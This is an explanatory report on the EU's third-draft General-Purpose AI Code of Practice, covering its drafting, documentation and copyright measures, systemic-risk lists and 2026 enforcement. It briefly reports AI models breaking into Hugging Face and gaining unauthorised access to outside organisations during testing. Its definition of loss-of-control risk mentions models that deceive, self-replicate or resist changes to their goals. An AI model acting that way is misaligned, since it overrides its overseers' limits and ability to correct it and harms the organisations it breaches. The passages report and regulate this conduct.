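# The Third Draft of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (March 2025)

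## How the Code was drafted, from the AI Act to the final text

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments that helps companies comply with the rules for general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. These models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025 under the AI Office, the department of the European Commission that supervises these models. They published three drafts before the final text, the third on 11 March 2025.

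### What the AI Act requires of providers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its rules on general-purpose models bind the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model and places it on the EU market. Under Article 53, providers have four duties. They must keep technical documentation about the model and give it to the AI Office on request, and they must give information to "downstream" companies that build products on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

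Systemic risk is the Act's term for a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with significant effects on the EU market, that can spread at scale. Article 51 classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models in existence. Because this is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding this threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins, which it can't do with capabilities.

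Article 55 gives providers of systemic-risk models four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 is short and doesn't specify which evaluations a provider should run, how often to run them, or how much risk is too much. Article 56 leaves that detail to codes of practice, which the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate. A provider that signs such a code (a signatory) can rely on it to show compliance. Providers that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance by other adequate means.

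In the preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), however, signatories recognise that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". They also accept that they must assess and reduce systemic risks even where the Code has gaps. The drafters saw the Code as a possible stopgap until Europe has a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard that does carry a legal presumption of compliance.

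The benefits of signing are mostly practical. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they kept to the Code. The Act also lets the Commission take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

### The drafters and their first two drafts

The AI Office chose thirteen chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups. It selected them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright scholar, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt only with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher, chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chaired the group on technical safeguards,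 and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on governance.

About 1,000 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments commented in writing and in meetings, but the chairs wrote the drafts. Model providers also had dedicated workshops with the chairs. For the last round, the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on other firms' models.

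An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The first draft followed on 14 November and drew 354 written responses. The second came out on 19 December. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), the drafters had reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures. A commitment is a general promise, and its measures set out what a signatory must do to keep it. The second draft also introduced preliminary examples of key performance indicators (KPIs) for checking whether a company had complied with a measure. Participants had until 15 January 2025 to respond and sent 336 submissions.

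The Commission had expected the third draft in the week of 17 February. It appeared about three weeks late, on 11 March, with feedback due by 30 March. Participants had 19 days to read and respond to a text that the drafters had substantially rearranged, and the drafters then had about a month to meet the Act's deadline of 2 May.

### The shape of the third draft

The third draft has 18 commitments. Two, on documentation and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The other 16 apply only to providers of systemic-risk models. The first of these is to adopt a Safety and Security Framework, a document setting out how the company will assess systemic risks, reduce them and decide whether they are acceptable. The next few cover, in order, assessing risks throughout the model's life, identifying them, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Later ones deal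 with safeguards, outside assessors and incident reports. The drafters listed the commitments in one short document and put the measures in separate documents, so that readers could see what a company was promising without reading all the detail.

The drafters also removed the KPIs and told stakeholders not to expect any in the final version. A firm can often meet a numerical target without making its model safer. The drafters touched on that problem in the draft's general principles, where they said they wanted measures that would resist circumvention and avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics".

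The drafters replaced the KPIs with sharper reporting commitments. The risk that companies would game an indicator is a good reason to drop a bad one, but it less clearly justifies dropping them all, because without agreed indicators the AI Office has to judge compliance largely from what companies tell it. How well the new commitments make up for the loss depends on how well the AI Office can check the reports, and in 2025 it had no enforcement powers to do so.

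The draft also assumes that there will be only "a small number" of systemic-risk models and of companies providing them, so few companies would ever face the 16 commitments. The drafters thought information from the AI Office seemed to confirm this. The assumption matters because a handful of very large developers can meet demands that might overwhelm a start-up.

The drafters themselves saw one weak point: the many companies that modify someone else's model might become providers in their own right. They wanted to limit these companies' duties to the modification, and left the details to the AI Office. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally does not become its provider if the modification uses less than a third of the original model's training compute.

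The European Commission, in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), expected the final Code in May.

### Pressure on the drafters, March to July 2025

The Code was not finished by the end of May. Meanwhile, many people with different aims tried to change the text or stop it.

In late March, members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They objected that the third draft had made the assessment of several risks to fundamental rights and democracy optional, and asked for it to be compulsory. Rightsholders' organisations thought the copyright measures were too weak.

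Bloomberg reported in April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose adopting the Code as it then stood. Technology companies also complained that parts of the draft, including external testing, went further than the Act.

By June the debate had shifted from the Code to when the AI Act's rules should take effect. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the EU's AI rules confusing and proposed pausing them. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral AI, published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop". It would cover both the rules on general-purpose models, due to apply a month later, and those on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

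The effect of this lobbying on the drafters is hard to judge. The letter of 3 July came a week before publication and was about dates, which the drafters did not control. Earlier lobbying had more time to influence them, but the two sides wanted opposite changes, so a change in the final text that pleased one side was not necessarily the result of that side's lobbying.

The final Code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply. It has no KPIs and is divided into three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The first two still contain one commitment each. The 16 commitments for systemic-risk models became ten, partly through merging. For example, the draft had separate commitments on keeping records and on publishing information, which the final text combines.

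### Who signed

Under Article 56, the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, must assess whether a code is adequate. When the drafters delivered the text, IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* still treated their endorsement as an open question, but it came within weeks. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that both bodies confirmed the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for showing compliance.

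On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and the German developer Aleph Alpha, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Google signed but warned that parts of the rules could slow AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said on 18 July that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

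By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 full signatories, plus xAI. All the large companies named above were still on it, as was Anthropic. Only small firms had left, and a few new signatories had joined, such as the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs. Meta was still missing, as were the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. The Code therefore covers most of the leading American and European developers but none of the leading Chinese ones. Developers that haven't signed are still bound by Articles 53 and 55 if they place their models on the EU market.

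### Enforcement up to December 2026

For the first year, providers had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. The AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it received information from companies and pressed them to improve their practices. It also set up a task force of signatories to help apply the Code consistently, which first met on 30 January 2026, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*.

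Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also fine companies up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027.

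The first substantive amendment of the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and left that start date unchanged. It delayed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The companies that wrote in July 2025 therefore got a delay for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models.

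The Code's text has not changed, and in September 2026 the Commission's page still offered the July 2025 version. But the Commission has added guidance on it. In October it published a report on how to interpret one commitment, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

The AI Office used its powers quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Borak (2026) reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency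 measures*). Regnier said the requests mostly concerned safety and copyright.

The requests followed disclosures by two signatories. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during security testing. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, also during tests. On 11 September Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for Brussels to make such a remark in connection with specific incidents.

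In October the Commission asked both companies about the breaches, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to enforce the Act and the Code in full. The signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to verify them. The drafters accepted this weakness in March 2025 when they replaced KPIs with reports.

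As of 6 December 2026, the Commission has not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to do so, perhaps within the month, but a spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

A case would be legally difficult because the Act exempts research activities and both breaches happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts have doubted that the Act covers this. The third draft is relevant because its second safety commitment was to begin assessing and reducing systemic risks while a model is still in development. The final Code kept this approach, requiring evaluations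 at set points throughout a model's life. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so the Commission can judge their conduct against commitments they made as well as against Article 55.

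## Documentation and copyright rules for all providers

Two commitments bind every signatory. The first covers what a provider must record about a model and who may see those records. The second covers copyright and was much more contentious.

### The Model Documentation Form

Under Measure I.1.1, a provider must have its documentation ready when it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed the required information in a long table. The third draft turned this table into the Model Documentation Form, which companies can complete partly by ticking boxes. It also recommended lengths for the written answers, such as 20 words on a model's architecture.

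In the form the European Commission published in March 2025, a provider gives the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training) and ticks the sources of its training data, such as web crawling, user data or data licensed from others. It also reports, to two significant digits, the computation used for training (for example, 2.4 × 10^25 operations) and the energy used in megawatt-hours. This precision is useful for computation because an order of magnitude alone wouldn't show the AI Office how close a model came to the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

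The third draft dropped several items from the second draft's table. Providers would no longer have to record where their training hardware was, the emissions from training, what share of the training data came from each source, or how they handled copyrighted material in that data.

Different recipients can see different items on a completed form. Under Measure I.1.2, providers must give downstream companies the items meant for them without waiting for a request. The AI Office gets its items only if it asks, and it must state its legal basis and purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary. National authorities must request their items through the AI Office, typically when they are checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. Providers can choose whether to make any of the form public. Measure I.1.3 requires providers to check the documentation for quality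 and protect it from unintended changes.

The Act's open-source exemption applies to all three measures if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and the provider publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The copyright commitment has no such exemption, so open-source developers that sign the Code also need a copyright policy.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that providers would have to disclose only contact details and that everything meaningful was optional. This is accurate for the documentation measures, although the second draft had also only encouraged companies to consider publishing the information. The AI Office was writing a separate template, outside the Code, for the public summary of training content.

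Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act* (2025), objected that downstream companies would no longer learn what a model's training data consisted of. It also regretted that only authorities would see information on energy use, the handling of personal or prohibited data, and certain evaluations. The second draft had already reserved those three items for authorities. But Hugging Face had a point about their value, since a company that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model has good reason to want to know how the developer tested it.

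Providers thought the form required too much information. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper on the second draft that Google Germany filed in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for bands instead of precise counts. The third draft's form has both bands and an exact figure for the number of parameters. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the same register, welcomed the closer alignment with the Act but objected to four remaining items: departures from standard model architecture, exact amounts of data, methods for generating synthetic data, and the computation a model uses when it runs. It said these items put trade secrets at risk or went beyond what the Act requires.

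The final form, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025), only partly addressed these objections. It omits the item on unusual architecture, and the extra documentation for systemic-risk models is now in the Safety and Security chapter. Providers must still describe how they generate synthetic data and report the computation for a sample task. The justification for reporting computation, given in a footnote, is that the Act's "energy consumption of the model" includes running the model as well as training it. The main concession was to give national authorities rougher figures than the AI Office.

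| Item in the final form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training computation | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |

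Under the final text, if downstream companies need more information to understand a model or comply with the Act, the provider must normally supply it within 14 days. The third draft had required only "a timely manner". The final text also shortens the time for which providers must keep old versions of the documentation. The third draft set this at ten years after a model's withdrawal from the market, which the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice*. In the final text, the ten years run from the model's release. For a model released in 2026 and withdrawn in 2032, the provider can discard old versions in 2036 instead of 2042.

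### The six copyright measures

EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out. Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive provides for this opt-out, called a rights reservation. The AI Act requires providers to have a copyright policy, which must cover, in particular, how they identify and respect these reservations.

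The measures in the European Commission's third draft set out the details of that policy. Some are firm duties, while others require only "best efforts" or the weaker "reasonable efforts". A few actions are merely encouraged.

**Measure I.2.1** requires each signatory to set out its copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and make someone in the company responsible for it. The second draft also required a public summary, which the third only encourages. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) thought the change made sense, since the AI Act doesn't require providers to publish their policies.

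**Measure I.2.2** covers what crawlers may collect. Signatories must not circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls, but they need only make reasonable efforts to avoid "piracy domains", and only those that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as such. The broader, vaguer second draft called for reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access to protected content and reasonable measures to avoid "widely known" piracy websites, taking official lists into account. A rule based on official lists is easier for companies to follow and for the AI Office to check, but it misses piracy sites that the authorities haven't yet recognised.

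**Measure I.2.3** covers rights reservations. Signatories must obey robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages of a website they may not collect. For other machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to an image, they need only make best efforts, and only if the method came out of a cross-industry standard-setting process or is widely adopted and generally agreed. The second draft made the same distinction, but it also required signatories to publish the names of their crawlers and how those crawlers respond to robots.txt. The third draft instead requires "reasonable measures" to enable rightsholders to obtain this information, and gives publication as one example. The third draft also encourages companies with search engines to ensure that opting out of AI training doesn't make a site harder to find, which matters to publishers that depend on search traffic.

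**Measure I.2.4** covers data that a signatory didn't crawl itself and has no permission from the rightsholders to use. Under the second draft, a company buying a private dataset had to make "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to seek assurances from the seller about copyright status and lawful access, check whether they were plausible, and, if they were insufficient, assess the dataset itself, partly by looking at random samples. The third draft requires only reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that gathered the data had obeyed robots.txt, for instance by looking at the seller's website. The measure doesn't specify what a company should do if they hadn't.

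**Measure I.2.5** requires signatories to make reasonable efforts to stop a model from memorising protected works to the point that it repeatedly produces infringing output. They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, unless the model is open source. The second draft called for best efforts to prevent overfitting (when a model learns its training examples too closely), so that output wouldn't be "identical or recognisably similar" to protected works.

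**Measure I.2.6** requires a contact point and a way for rightsholders to complain. The second draft let them complain that a company had trained on their works without authorisation. The third limits complaints to breaches of the company's commitments under the copyright section, and lets the company refuse to act on manifestly unfounded or excessive complaints. But it also removes the second draft's exemption from complaint handling for small and medium-sized companies.

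### How the measures work for one publisher

Suppose a newspaper publisher keeps its articles behind a paywall and disallows AI crawlers in its robots.txt file. Someone copies the articles to a pirate site that no court or authority has identified as such. A data company also sells a dataset containing the articles to an AI developer that has signed the Code.

The draft protects publishers' own websites well. A developer's crawler may not get around paywalls and must obey robots.txt. If it breaks either rule, the publisher can complain under Measure I.2.6.

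The pirate site has no paywall to bypass, and the crawler reads the pirate's robots.txt file rather than the publisher's. Since no authority has recognised the site as a piracy domain, the developer doesn't have to avoid it. An opt-out in the articles' metadata might help if the pirate hasn't removed it and the developer must make best efforts to respect that opt-out method. Under the second draft, the publisher could at least have argued that the site was widely known, or that copying from it was not lawful access.

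For the dataset, the developer must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the seller's crawler obeyed robots.txt. The crawler may well have done so even if the seller took the articles from the pirate site. The measure does not require the developer to find out whether the seller bypassed a paywall or used pirated copies.

The publisher would also struggle to complain about the pirated copies, because it would have to show that the developer had broken the Code, and the developer may have done everything the Code required. The publisher could still sue for copyright infringement, because lawful access remains a condition of the text and data mining exception, but it would first have to discover that the developer had used its articles.

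### What rightsholders objected to

A coalition of authors, performers and other rightsholders published a joint statement against the draft on 28 March 2025. According to Music Business Worldwide's *European Union's latest draft AI Code of Practice renders copyright 'meaningless'*, its members included IFPI, which represents the recording industry. In STM's *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act's GPAI*, the coalition argued that copyright law requires compliance, not just "reasonable efforts". It objected that the draft treated access as lawful if companies respected technical barriers and avoided a narrow set of piracy sites, and that robots.txt was the only opt-out they had to obey. It concluded that having no Code would be better than adopting this one.

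CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, reached the same conclusion in *From Bad to Worse* (2025). It feared that the wording on paywalls would suggest that AI companies could use anything without a paywall, and that the word "repeatedly" in the measure on outputs implied that a single infringement might be allowed. The Swedish Rights Alliance focused on piracy in *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft* (2025). It argued that because there are so many pirate services and court cases take so long, AI companies could essentially gain access to all books, films, music and games without paying for them.

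Some of these criticisms overstate how much had changed. The second draft had already applied a "best efforts" standard to metadata opt-outs, though CEPIC wrote that the third draft had downgraded them to it. The drafters had weakened transparency about opt-outs from a duty to publish to a duty to take reasonable measures, but both CEPIC and the coalition treated it as removed entirely. The two texts better support the objections on piracy sites and third-party datasets, since the third draft plainly required less in both cases.

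In *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), COMMUNIA, an association that defends the public domain and users' rights, welcomed some of the changes that rightsholders disliked. It thought that requiring companies to ensure "lawful access" risked creating a conflicting interpretation of that term in EU law, and that targeting output merely because it resembled a protected work endangered users' freedoms. But it objected to the loss of public information. The European system relies on creators opting out and enforcing their choice, which they can't do if they don't know what AI companies are doing.

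COMMUNIA also disagreed with the chairs about robots.txt. The chairs argued that they could demand full compliance only with an opt-out based on an international standard, and that robots.txt was the only such opt-out. COMMUNIA replied that the directive requires only that an opt-out be machine-readable, and that robots.txt was not designed for text and data mining. It is particularly unsuitable for music and film because they mostly reach the public through other companies' platforms, and a musician can't edit a streaming service's robots.txt file.

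The drafters gave rightsholders a general answer in the recitals, writing that the copyright section "in no way affects the application and enforcement" of EU copyright law. Courts still decide whether a company has infringed copyright, so a company that made best efforts to respect an opt-out but failed could satisfy the Code and still lose its case. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* makes this point about companies that train models in the EU, because the duty to respect opt-outs there is absolute.

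This answers the charge that the draft rewrote copyright law, but it doesn't make the draft very useful to anyone. The German book trade association Börsenverein argued that AI companies that follow the Code should not remain exposed to private lawsuits, and that the drafters had settled open legal questions at authors' expense. The same point also makes COMMUNIA's complaint the most serious in one respect, because if rightsholders must enforce their rights in court, they need evidence, and the third draft gave them less of it than the second.

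AI companies were not satisfied either. In its paper, Google Germany had called the second draft's opt-out rules unworkable and asked for "reasonable efforts" on both opt-outs and dataset checks. The third draft kept "best efforts" for opt-outs but greatly reduced the dataset checks. Boniface de Champris of the technology lobby group CCIA still thought the copyright and transparency obligations threatened trade secrets, as Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*.

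### What changed in the final Copyright chapter

According to Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI Code*, the dispute helped delay the Code because the drafters struggled to write a text that both AI developers and the creative industries were comfortable with. The published version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025), has five measures instead of six.

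| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of copyright policy | Publish | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Access to content | Reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access | Do not bypass paywalls | Do not bypass paywalls |
| Piracy sites | Reasonable measures to avoid widely known sites | Reasonable efforts to avoid officially recognised sites | Exclude officially recognised sites |
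| Robots.txt | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Other machine-readable opt-outs | Best efforts | Best efforts | Comply, if standardised or widely adopted and agreed |
| Information about crawlers | Publish | Reasonable measures to make it available | Publish and notify rightsholders of updates |
| Third-party datasets | Seek assurances or assess the data | Reasonable efforts to ask about robots.txt | No measure |
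| Infringing output | Best efforts to prevent overfitting | Reasonable efforts against memorisation | Appropriate and proportionate safeguards |
| Complaints | About unauthorised use in training | About breaches of the Code | About breaches of the Code, with a duty to act on them |

Rightsholders got firmer wording in several places. The drafters removed "reasonable efforts" from the duty on piracy sites and "best efforts" from the duty on other opt-outs, as both rightsholders and COMMUNIA had wanted. They also removed "repeatedly" from the measure on outputs, along with the term "memorisation", which the chair explained at the last plenary session is technical and has no legal definition. Companies must now deal with complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, which partly answers the coalition's objection that the complaints process produced no results.

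The final Code commits signatories to enabling rightsholders to obtain information about crawlers "by making public such information", whereas the third draft mentioned publication only as an example. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) overlooks this change when it says the final text drops all public disclosure commitments, though the claim is true of the policy summary.

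The deletion of Measure I.2.4 was the biggest loss for rightsholders. The chair told the plenary that all categories of stakeholders had criticised the measure. The drafters added a sentence stating that copyright law still applies to content that third parties have scraped. A small part of the measure survives in the Model Documentation Form, where providers must describe how they obtained the rights to data previously acquired from third parties, unless the public training summary already covers this. Only the AI Office and national authorities can see that answer.

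The final Code therefore doesn't help the publisher in the example with the dataset, and it leaves the pirate site open to crawlers until a court or public authority recognises the site as an infringer. It includes neither the proper checks on third-party data nor the wider definition of piracy that the coalition requested in its joint statement.

Industry reactions to the final text were mixed. BSA (2025), which represents software companies, welcomed its protection of trade secrets and its reference to the text and data mining exception. The German digital association Bitkom thought the treatment of third-party data gave companies more legal certainty, but criticized the paperwork for rightsholders' complaints. Google's reservations on signing included "departures from EU copyright law", according to Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice*.

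## Which risks companies must assess

The AI Act requires providers to assess systemic risks, but its articles don't list them. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also affect the EU market, either through the models' wide reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The third draft turned this definition into one list of risks that providers must always assess and another of risks they must assess only in some cases.

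### The four selected risks

Appendix 1.1 of the draft names four "selected" risks, which every provider of a systemic-risk model must assess:

- Cyber offence: the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use such weapons.
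- Harmful manipulation: the model could distort people's behaviour, particularly over a long conversation, so that they take decisions they wouldn't otherwise have taken and significant harm follows on a large scale. This includes large-scale fraud.
- Loss of control: people could become unable to oversee and control an autonomous model. This covers models that deceive, replicate themselves or resist changes to their goals, and models whose own AI research could unpredictably produce dangerous successors.

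A provider must assess all four risks even if it believes its model is harmless. Under Measure II.3.2, it must also develop at least one scenario for each, describing how the model could lead to the harm. Appendix 1.4 lists possible sources of risk to draw on, including capabilities such as long-term planning, tendencies such as discriminatory bias, and circumstances such as the number of users.

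### The test for other risks

Appendix 1.2 lists risks that might be systemic. Some concern public safety, such as major accidents. Others concern fundamental rights, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. The rest concern society as a whole, such as risks to the environment, financial stability and democratic processes, and risks from false or hateful content.

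Measure II.3.1 requires a provider to assess such a risk if it is a reasonably foreseeable systemic risk of the model and is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. To decide this, the provider considers research, similar models and the views of experts and affected groups. It also considers the typical features of systemic risks described in Appendix 1.3, such as harm that spreads quickly or is hard to reverse.

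Suppose a recruitment company uses a systemic-risk model to rank job applications, and the model ranks people with foreign-sounding names lower. The model's provider could easily foresee this, since Appendix 1.4 mentions discriminatory bias. The harm could spread widely if many employers use products built on the model. But older and weaker models are biased too, so the provider could conclude that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and needn't be assessed. That conclusion would be harder to defend if the model could infer an applicant's ethnicity from subtle clues that weaker models miss.

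A provider must assess any risk in Appendix 1.2 that meets both conditions, and must document its selection in the Model Report, its report to the AI Office on the model's risks and safeguards. Critics called these risks "optional" or "voluntary", which is too strong for the measure's wording but fairly describes how it would work in practice. The provider applies the test itself and can rule out most familiar harms on the ground that weaker models cause them too. The drafters also invited the criticism by describing these, in their summary of changes, as risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future".

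### How the list changed between drafts

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) had six risks on its mandatory list, the European Commission's second draft had five, and the third had four.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
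| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, including disinformation and election interference | Mandatory, including election interference | Mandatory, with no mention of elections |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Only if it meets the test |
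| Privacy | May be considered | Additional risk | Only if it meets the test |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | Additional risk | Only if it meets the test |

Discrimination was the only risk that the third draft removed entirely from the mandatory list. The second draft's description of this risk closely fits the hiring example, since it mentioned "high-stakes automated decision systems" and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to products built on them. Under that draft, the provider in the example would have had to assess the bias whether or not weaker models shared it.

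The third draft kept manipulation on the list but defined it more narrowly. The first draft covered disinformation and loss of trust in the media, and the second covered harmful distortions of public discourse. The third instead concerned decisions people take as a result of manipulation. A campaign to mislead voters could still qualify, but providers would have to determine that themselves.

In *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to Virkkunen, groups including the children's rights organisation 5Rights and the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 complained that the third draft had downgraded fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images to voluntary measures. The complaint is right about discrimination but overstated for the abusive images, which had never been on the mandatory list. The second draft was also inconsistent about its additional risks, since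 one section committed signatories to considering them while another only "invited" signatories to draw from them. It already listed whether a risk was specific to high-impact capabilities as one consideration in identifying risks, and the third draft made this a condition.

### The legal argument over "specific"

The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, made the fullest legal case against the lists in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It pointed out that Article 3(65) names fundamental rights and that Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, gives discrimination and harm to privacy as examples. It objected that the drafters required both that a model be advanced enough to count as a systemic-risk model and that each risk arise from its advanced capabilities. CDT thought scale should count too, because one biased model can affect many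 products. It also found it odd that the Commission could set aside a technical standard for neglecting fundamental rights but might accept a code that did the same.

The Act's negotiators took a similar view in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas et al., 2025). The signatories were five sitting members of the European Parliament, two former members, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states. They argued that the drafters had confused the test for which models to regulate with the question of which risks those models pose. In their view, once a model is classified as posing systemic risk, its provider must assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, without those risks having to pass any further test.

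The Act weakens this argument by including "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in its definition of the risk, not just in its rules for classifying models. The negotiators quoted the part of the definition about fundamental rights but not these words. On the drafters' reading, however, it's hard to see why the legislators chose the examples in Recital 110, since weaker models already cause many of those harms, including bias and disinformation. A recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. The text therefore favors the drafters' reading, though the critics had the stronger argument about what the legislators intended.

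CDT also argued that discrimination could meet the drafters' test. It cited research finding that larger language models can be more prejudiced against African-American English even as they get better at understanding it. This finding would make it harder for a provider to dismiss bias as an old problem. But a risk that grows with a model's capabilities isn't necessarily specific to the most advanced models, and the draft didn't specify how large a difference would be enough.

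CAIDP instead relied on Article 56(4), under which codes should have clear objectives and take account of the interests of affected people. This is a weaker basis because the provision doesn't specify which risks a code must cover.

### The predicted effects on assessors and downstream companies

Several other safeguards in the draft depended on which risks a provider selected. Outside assessors, for example, only had to examine those risks. CDT pointed out that nothing required them to check whether the provider had wrongly left one out. Providers also had to define an unacceptable level of each selected risk, but not of discrimination if they had ruled it out.

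*Civil society's urgent warning* predicted that providers would argue they needn't tell downstream companies about risks the providers hadn't selected. The recruitment company in the example would then have to discover the bias itself. The Model Documentation Form wouldn't help much, because only the authorities would be told how the provider had looked for bias in its data.

WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that works on video and technology, concluded that providers shouldn't decide alone which systemic risks to assess. It asked for a standardised process.

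### Whether other laws cover the gap

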